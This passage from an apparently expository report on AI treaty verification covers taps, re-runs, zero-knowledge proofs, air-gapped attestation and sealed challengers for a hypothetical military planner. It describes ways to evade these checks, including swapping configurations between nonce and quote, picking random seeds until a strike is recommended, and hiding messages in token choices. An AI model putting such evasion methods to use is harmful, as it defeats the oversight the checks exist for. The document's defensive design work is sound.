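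Memory challenges check whether a server holds anything undeclared. A device next to the server requests the contents of randomly chosen memory locations and times the reply. Cankaya estimates that reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. If the testing state first fills all the memory with random data, fast replies show there was no room for anything else. The planner's weights can then be reloaded through the tap. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers takes tens of minutes, and wiping their disks takes hours. As of 2026, Cankaya knew of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

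The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot combining network taps with re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has racks of H100s where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Taps are already common in banking and telecommunications, but neither project has yet shown that the complete design can withstand attacks by a state.

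### Rounding errors and honest mismatches

Re-running a question on different hardware can give a different answer even if nobody has cheated. Computers round each sum, so the order of addition matters, and different hardware can add the same numbers in a different order. On a machine that rounds to four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001.

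An AI chip splits each large sum among many circuits, and the split depends on the chip, the software and the number of questions it handles at once. Different splits can round the result slightly differently, which can change the next word when two candidates are almost equally likely. Every word after that can then differ too. If the trusted cluster generated its own answer and compared the texts, it could therefore report a mismatch for an honest planner.

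One solution is to accept small differences. The cluster feeds the recorded answer back into the model and checks, word by word, whether the model's calculations fit it, so an early difference cannot spread. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the words at once. Cankaya describes DiFR, a method that works this way and can detect changes as small as storing the weights with fewer bits. The auditing system by Jin and colleagues also accepts results within a rounding tolerance. To save computation, it recalculates only a block of the model's layers from the recorded values at the block's edges. However, this recalculation runs inside a processor's TEE, which the two states would have to replace with their trusted cluster.

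Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Further training could change the weights so slightly that the results on ordinary questions stay within the tolerance. A dishonest server could also choose among the acceptable words to send hidden messages.

The other solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. According to Cankaya, this requires a record of the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of questions processed together). Only the batch size changes during normal use, and recording it takes one number per step. The trusted cluster can then imitate the original order of addition, even on a different kind of chip. Cankaya demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters. The planner has 125 times as many, and the demonstration software was not built for speed, but Cankaya sees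 the remaining work as engineering rather than new science. Verde, an alternative, fixes the order of addition in advance and calculates at higher precision, which gives identical results on several types of NVIDIA chip.

The planner's light workload makes an exact match easier. It could answer one question at a time, keeping the batch size at one, and the trusted cluster could use the same chips and software. The states would also have to control any randomness in how the planner chooses words. If the deploying state could choose the random numbers, it could try thousands of them until the genuine planner recommended a strike, and the re-run would still match. Deriving the random numbers from a hash of the question would remove that choice. An operator could still reword the question repeatedly, but the tap would record the attempts.

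### How many answers to re-run

Sampling saves work because a cheater does not know in advance which answers the testing state will choose. Let f be the fraction of recorded answers that came from a substituted model, and k the number that the cluster re-runs. The chance of finding at least one substitution is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the answers are substitutes and the cluster re-runs 300, the chance is

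1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

Cankaya's figures show how quickly the required sample grows as cheating becomes rarer:

| Answers re-run | Chance of detection if 1% are substitutes | Chance of detection if 0.1% are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula assumes that each draw has the same chance f of hitting a substitute, independently of the other draws, and that a re-run always exposes one. The testing state must therefore choose individual answers at random, and only after the deploying state has committed to the record. If it instead picked ten days out of 30 and drew all 300 answers from those days, then regardless of the formula's result, a deploying state that cheated on only one day would have a two-in-three chance of escaping detection.

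When the total number of answers is large, it hardly affects the sample size needed, so checking a small fraction of the answers is enough for a big data centre. For a small total, the formula slightly understates the chance of detection, because the cluster never checks the same answer twice. At five questions an hour, the planner gives 3,600 answers a month. If 36 of them are substitutes, checking a sample of 300 has about a 95.7% chance of finding at least one.

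A single decisive substitution is the greater danger. If the deploying state replaces one answer out of 3,600, the chance that a sample of 300 includes it is only

300 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.3%

Cankaya argues that even a small chance of detection can deter a state that needs to keep its cheating secret, provided that this chance multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. That reasoning works for a slow build-up of forbidden AI but is weaker for a state on the edge of war, which may care little about being caught next month. A better answer is to re-run all of the planner's work. The planner is busy for only 60 hours a month, so an equally fast cluster could easily keep up.

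More checks also mean more false alarms. If one honest answer in 1,000 fails to match because of a technical fault, 300 checks in a month have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 3,600 would produce three or four. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical faults, and agreeing on how much the deploying state must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

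### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted cluster. It lets one party prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. For the planner, the deploying state would prove that a model whose weights match the commitment from the test site produces a given answer to a given question. It could create the proof on any hardware, and the testing state could check it on its own computer. The proof would be convincing without a chip key, sealed server or jointly guarded room.

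Ordinary proofs of this kind hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers. They also treat the question and answer as public. The commanders' conversation is secret, so the proof would also have to show that the hidden text matches the hashes from the tap, which takes more computation.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. In Cankaya's survey, an early system called ZKML took about an hour to produce one for a model with 81 million parameters, using 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. For the largest model in the survey, which has 13 billion parameters, the zkLLM system proved one pass over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single NVIDIA A100. Jin and colleagues put the overhead of the best systems at thousands of times the computation needed to run the model, with up to 15 minutes for one token from a 13-billion-parameter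 model.

A model writes one token per pass, but a single pass over the question and the complete answer can check every token, so checking a finished answer takes closer to 13 minutes in total than 13 minutes per token. In Cankaya's calculation, an operator with 200,000 chips serving a model of this size would need to set aside only 100 of them. Those 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and a day without a failure would give 95% confidence that under 0.028% of the answers were substitutes.

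The planner is much larger. In the zkLLM tests, the time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that continued up to 500 billion parameters, one proof would take

803 seconds × √(500 ÷ 13) ≈ 4,980 seconds, or 83 minutes

and 300 proofs would take about 17 days of chip time. It would be unwise to rely on that pattern so far beyond the tested sizes. If the time grew in direct proportion to the model's size, 300 proofs would take about 107 days of chip time, or 13 days on eight chips. Either way, a monthly sample seems affordable, if engineers can make the software work at this scale and spread such a large model across several chips. Proving all 3,600 answers would take far more hardware, so re-running in a trusted cluster is the better defence against a single decisive substitution.

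Rounding is a problem here too, because these proofs, unlike AI chips, work with whole numbers. zkLLM converts the model to whole numbers, which raised the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the converted model could still choose a different word than the planner did. Imitating the chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem. The two states could instead test and deploy a whole-number version of the planner, since the order of addition doesn't change a sum of whole numbers.

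### A second planner with no tap

Taps, re-runs and proofs can expose a substituted model on server A, but they cannot find an undeclared server B that has its own cable. Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden computing power by tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. This could work against a project that needs thousands of chips. But a second planner needs only eight, and even an excellent register could lose track of eight chips among the millions that manufacturers ship each year.

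The people involved with an untested planner may be easier to trace than its chips. The planner affects a crisis only if somebody uses its advice, so commanders, their staff and the technicians who maintain the terminals would have to know about it or be deceived. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work as checks that need no new technology. The value of these checks depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A planner for one headquarters might have only a few dozen users, all with security clearances and strong reasons to stay silent.

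## Attestation from air-gapped classified networks

The crisis planner is hypothetical, but frontier models already run on classified military networks. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where press reports and company statements show who supplies the models and how quickly the military replaces them.

### Models on American classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Officials expected the AI to be used for warfighting, intelligence and administration but left the details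 unclear, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) (2026) describes one deployment in more detail. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use them. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the military stays within agreed limits. A rival state could not expect the same access. It would also have trouble with the updates, because each new version of a safeguard would make the deployed configuration differ from the tested one.

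The classified deployments are separate from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which has recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August, the portal added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both cleared for sensitive but unclassified work (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil*). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil had first gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

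Public accounts of military-tuned models mostly concern this portal. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, notes that the portal and the classified systems differ in suppliers, deployment methods and security levels. ChatGPT Mil and other versions on the portal may therefore not run on the secret networks.

### Seven months to replace a model

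Anthropic's Claude was in use on classified networks before the May agreements, as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. The military used it to analyse intelligence data, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and the talks collapsed. The events that followed give a rough timetable for replacing a model in a working military system:

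- In late February 2026, President Trump banned Anthropic's products from government systems and allowed six months for the phaseout, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*.
- On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the military would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran.
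- On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete. Maven had switched months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, Vincent writes.
- In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The change took about seven months. If a testing state had examined a planner built on Claude in January, by October it would have held correct reference values for a system that nobody used. The dispute was over contract terms, which shows that a configuration can pass every test and still be dropped for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

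Models may be replaced more often in future. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wants several, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. If the planner could call any of three models and each were updated monthly, there would be 36 configurations a year. At three weeks each, the experts would need 108 weeks of testing every year. The two states would have to limit the planner to one model, slow its updates, or accept much shorter retests for most configurations.

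Official policy also doesn't reliably show which AI models agencies use. Breaking Defense mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

### Bringing in certificates and lists

A verifier normally fetches data over the internet while it checks a quote. What has to cross the air gap depends on where the verifier is. If it is in the testing state's capital, only the nonce has to go in and only the quote has to come out. If the deploying state refuses to release whole quotes, the verifier has to work inside the secret site, and someone has to bring in all the data it would normally fetch.

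| Item | Purpose | How to supply it offline | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Shows that the quote is new | A courier carries it in, or a device inside the site draws it | After one use |
| Certificates | Link the chip's key to its maker | Download them once for each chip and store them | When they expire, or when new firmware changes the key |
| Reference values | Show what the tested configuration should measure | Load them at the test site | At every approved update |
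| Revocation lists | Name keys and certificates that the maker no longer vouches for | Bring in a new list on a disc, perhaps monthly | As soon as the maker revokes another key |
| Firmware status lists | Show which versions have known flaws | Bring them in with the revocation lists | When someone finds a new flaw |

Chip makers already support parts of offline attestation, since banks and governments also run isolated networks. Intel's software has an offline mode that uses a local cache. Staff export each server's identifying data, download the matching certificates and lists on a connected computer, and load them into the cache. AMD's customers can download the certificate for a chip's key in advance and store it on the server. NVIDIA offers a verifier that runs locally and can read reference values from files, but its revocation check normally uses an online service.

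A stored revocation list can be out of date. If a courier brings a new list every 30 days, a key that the maker revokes the day after a delivery will pass for another 29 days. The verifier can catch this late by keeping old quotes and checking them again when the next list arrives. It also needs a clock that the deploying state cannot set back, or its staff could make an expired list look current. A simple extra protection is to number the lists and have the verifier refuse any with a lower number than the last.

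### A nonce that takes three days

The nonce is much harder to handle offline. Suppose the treaty allows the deploying state three days to answer. A courier delivers the nonce at nine on Monday morning and collects the quote at nine on Thursday. If the commanders have been using an altered planner, the staff could do this on Monday night:

1. They shut down the altered planner and start the tested one, which might take 20 minutes, including the time to load a terabyte of weights.
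2. They enter the nonce, and the hardware signs a quote within seconds.
3. They restart the altered planner, which takes another 20 minutes.

The commanders are without their planner for about 40 of the 4,320 minutes, less than 1% of the time. The quote is genuine, its measurements match, and it contains the right nonce, but it proves only that the tested planner ran at some point between Monday and Thursday.

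A verifier outside an air-gapped site cannot send challenges at random moments and demand each answer within seconds, as it could on a connected network. The two states can either ensure that switching configurations leaves a trace or put the source of the challenges inside the site.

The TPM's reset counter would reveal a reboot, but the staff could close the planner's confidential virtual machine and open another without rebooting. To make this detectable, the planner's virtual machine could create a new key pair whenever it starts, keep the private key only in its encrypted memory, and include the public key in every quote. If the March and April quotes contain the same public key, the same virtual machine produced both. The staff might still have paused it in between to run something else on the AI chips. The chips would then have reset and lost their session keys, and the planner's measured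 software could record that in its log.

A stronger remedy is a sealed challenger, a small device beside the server that draws its own nonces and times the answers. Both states would have to vet it like any other shared hardware. It works because a switch takes time. The registers clear only at a fresh start, so even a one-word change to the system prompt means loading the weights again. At the transfer speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, eight parallel connections would need

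1,000 gigabytes ÷ (8 × 3.5 gigabytes per second) ≈ 36 seconds

to load the altered planner, and as long again to restore the tested one. A challenge every 30 seconds, with five seconds to answer, leaves no room for this. It also means 86,400 challenges in a 30-day month. If one in 100,000 failed because of an ordinary glitch, more than half of all months would bring a false alarm, so the device should ask again at once before it records a failure.

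The deploying state may fear that a chosen nonce could trigger a hidden function in a foreign chip. Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols where their monitoring equipment needs random numbers. In a simple coin-flip protocol, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can steer the result.

Resident inspectors could act as the challenger. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna, Utah. Inspectors for the planner could work in the next room, show a nonce to a scanner at times they choose, and time the reply with a stopwatch. The deploying state would then have foreigners living at a command site, perhaps during the crisis itself. Cankaya suggests that a host could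 insist on teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another.

Surprise visits are much weaker against this trick. If the inspectors need two hours to get from the airport to the server, the staff can easily finish a 20-minute restart before they arrive. Visits are useful for checking what a restart cannot restore, such as broken seals, counters and logs. The best arrangement for the planner is probably a sealed challenger, with a few visits a year to examine its case and cabling. Cankaya warns that a state can practise attacks in secret on a replica, so the designers should assume that the deploying state has built a copy of the challenger and spent months trying to defeat it. The challenger checks only the server next to it, so finding a second planner is a separate task.

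### What a valid answer gives away

An honest deploying state has its own reason to dislike attestation quotes, because even a perfect quote contains details unrelated to compliance.

| Detail | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Firmware versions | Which known flaws the server still has |
| Chip numbers | How many machines the planner uses, and when the state replaces one |
| A new commitment | The date of each update |
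| Reset counts and clock readings | Power cuts, maintenance and how quickly the staff recover |
| The fact of an answer | That the program exists and is still running |

A series of attestations reveals more than any single one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series about AI training could expose the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use and hiring. Similarly, if the planner's commitment changes once a month for a year and then three times in one week, the rival may conclude that the deploying state is preparing for something. Daley adds that a state has to consider what better AI might later extract from data its rival has stored.

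The chip's owner reveals some information before sending any attestation answer. To download an AMD certificate, the owner has to tell AMD's server which chip it is for and which firmware version the chip runs. The deploying state can obscure which chips and versions it uses by requesting certificates for every chip it has bought, at several firmware versions, and using only a few of them.

The program's existence is less secret here than it would be elsewhere, since the deploying state revealed it by bringing the planner to the test site. Its location and the number of headquarters that use it may still be secret.

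### One-way links and one-bit answers

Sites that cannot allow an ordinary network connection sometimes use a one-way link, or data diode. In a common design, a light source on one side transmits to a receiver on the other, and no fibre runs back. An inward link could deliver revocation lists and reference values to the planner's verifier, but someone could also use it to send malicious data. An outward link could carry the verdict, at the risk of leaking secrets. Together, the two links would amount to a two-way connection, so a site keeping a strict air gap would use at most one of them and move everything else by hand.

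A one-way link can still leak secrets through the timing of its signals or unused parts of a message's header. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that erases these hidden signals, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. For the planner, sending the verdict at the same time every day would help.

The deploying state will also want an officer to review each message before release. With a sealed challenger, this review can take days without weakening the evidence, because the challenger has already timed the server's answers. A reviewer can read a list of software versions and strike out the secret ones, but cannot spot secrets hidden in a signature, which looks like random data. Many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, and a sabotaged chip could choose that number so that the signature leaks a few bits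 of a secret to anyone who knows the method.

The remedy is to release one bit, pass or fail. That bit still needs protection against forgery, or the deploying state could write "pass" itself. A method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1979 solves this without new random data. Before the two states seal the device, it generates two long random codes for each day of the coming year, one for pass and one for fail, and gives both states the hash of every code. Each day it releases one code:

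- The deploying state's reviewer hashes the code and checks it against the two hashes for that day. If it matches either one, the message can carry only one bit.
- The testing state makes the same check and learns whether the code means pass or fail.

The deploying state cannot turn a fail into a pass, because it would have to work back from a hash to the missing code. It could withhold a bad result and blame a technical fault, so the treaty should count a missing result as a failure. Each daily verdict then reveals at most one bit, or 365 bits a year, while a single five-kilobyte quote contains about 40,000.

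This leaves the testing state with no information about the cause of a failure. The states would need to agree on steps for finding the cause, starting with disclosing the name of the item that changed and going as far as a visit.

### Information barriers in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors worked on much the same problem long before AI inspection. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, an inspector can measure the radiation it emits. But a detailed measurement can reveal the weapon's design, which the owner must keep secret. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria inside a closed box, and shows only a green or red light.

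The inspectors have to authenticate the box, which means confirming that it measures correctly and has no hidden switch that always turns the light green. The host has to certify that it is safe to use near a weapon and cannot store or send out secrets. These needs conflict over who holds the box last, because the host fears a hidden recorder if the inspectors bring it, and the inspectors fear a hidden switch if the host keeps it overnight. The inspectors also cannot take the box home to examine after a measurement, because the host will not let it leave.

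Britain and Norway began working together on verifying nuclear warhead dismantlement in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed their real positions, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed host and British experts playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The inspectors were able to follow a mock bomb, which contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, through a mock dismantlement without seeing anything the host wanted to hide. The two countries had built the information barrier jointly, which helped both sides accept it. It remained unclear how to trust equipment that the other side has held, and how inspectors can be sure that the object they see at the start is a real warhead.

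The planner's sealed verifier is an information barrier for software. Its task is easier than measuring radiation in one respect, because a matching hash shows that two files are identical bit for bit, whereas radiation measurements are noisy and a green light may show only that a container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium. The two states also avoid the starting-point problem from the Norwegian exercise, because the testing state examined the original planner at the test site.

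Warhead verification is an imperfect comparison because a warhead's radiation changes slowly and predictably, so one set of criteria can serve for years. A planner updated every fortnight would need 26 new reference values a year, and each delivery would be a chance to slip in a false one. The verifier should accept a new value only if both states have signed it and it carries the next number in a series. A planner also needs far more checks than a warhead, because staff can swap one planner for another in 20 minutes, but nobody can build a spare warhead in that time.

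### Whether more assurance always costs more secrecy

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that verification of AI could defeat itself. The argument draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain the rarity of arms control by the fact that access which reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. Daley thinks AI turns this into a loop:

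1. A state fears that its rival will learn too much, so it restricts access.
2. Restricted access leaves doubt about compliance.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which revives the original fear.

Better analysis does not necessarily break the loop, because software that is better at finding violations is also better at finding secrets.

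*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that states have accepted disclosures at least as serious as the location of a data centre. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and states let inspectors and their equipment come physically close to secrets. The strongest systems of nuclear verification have had no known major failure, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. The two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range missiles. This history shows that secrecy does not always prevent verification. But Baker wrote about training on large numbers of chips and assumed that engineers would first develop inspection methods that protect secrets, and a military headquarters in a crisis is more sensitive than most data centres.

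One technical reply is to separate the evidence of compliance from other information. Daley calls this filterability, and wants the inspected state to be able to check what its rival collected and kept. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form, and the verifier's radio and sound sensors send out only an alarm. Daley considers it unproven that such filters would hold against a hostile state, and notes that they don't limit what spies learn from other sources.

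Replacing a monthly quote with a sealed challenger that checks every 30 seconds gives the testing state far more assurance about the planner, while the site discloses less because it releases one bit a day instead of a full quote. The simple argument that more assurance requires more disclosure is therefore wrong for the planner, but it is much stronger for the search for an undeclared second planner. To rule one out, inspectors would want to see rooms, terminals and staff across the command network, and no device can reduce all that to a pass-or-fail signal. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their proposals partly to avoid this kind of intrusion.

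How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical measurement. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley recommends joint technical trials before governments fix their positions. Two states could hold such a trial for attestation, like the British and Norwegian exercise, using a harmless public model in place of the planner and taking turns as host.

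### Models carried on weapons

A drone or missile with a model on board is harder to check than a server. It may spend years in storage without power, leave on a few minutes' notice and never come back. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon excludes such devices. A weapon with a data link could still take orders from a model in the cloud, although OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board. The agreement separately bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control.

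Attestation can work in the depot. Inspectors could pick stored drones at random, switch them on, send each a nonce and compare the quotes with the manifest. The trouble is how soon the result goes out of date. Suppose a depot holds 2,000 drones and a technician needs five minutes to load new software into each. Twenty technicians could reload them all in

2,000 × 5 minutes ÷ 20 = 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours

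so the whole stock could change the day after the inspectors leave. The states could store each drone in a sealed container, which would protect the result until somebody opened it. They could also fit a loader that accepts only software with both states' signatures. A military would resist that, because crews at war may need to change a drone's software within days to cope with new jamming, and the rival whose signature they need might be the enemy.

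Challenging a drone after launch is practically impossible. Mittelsteadt's hashing device would broadcast its results from the drone, but transmitting on request helps an enemy find the drone. The device could instead store signed measurements during the flight, though these would usually be lost with the drone. Each weapon would need its own signing key, because an enemy that recovers a weapon can take it apart and extract the key.

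Wreckage could also serve as evidence. If the testing state recovered the memory chip from a crashed drone, it could hash the model and compare the result with the manifest, without relying on data from its rival. The deploying state would probably prevent this by encrypting the memory and erasing the key on impact, since an enemy who recovered the chip could otherwise copy the model.
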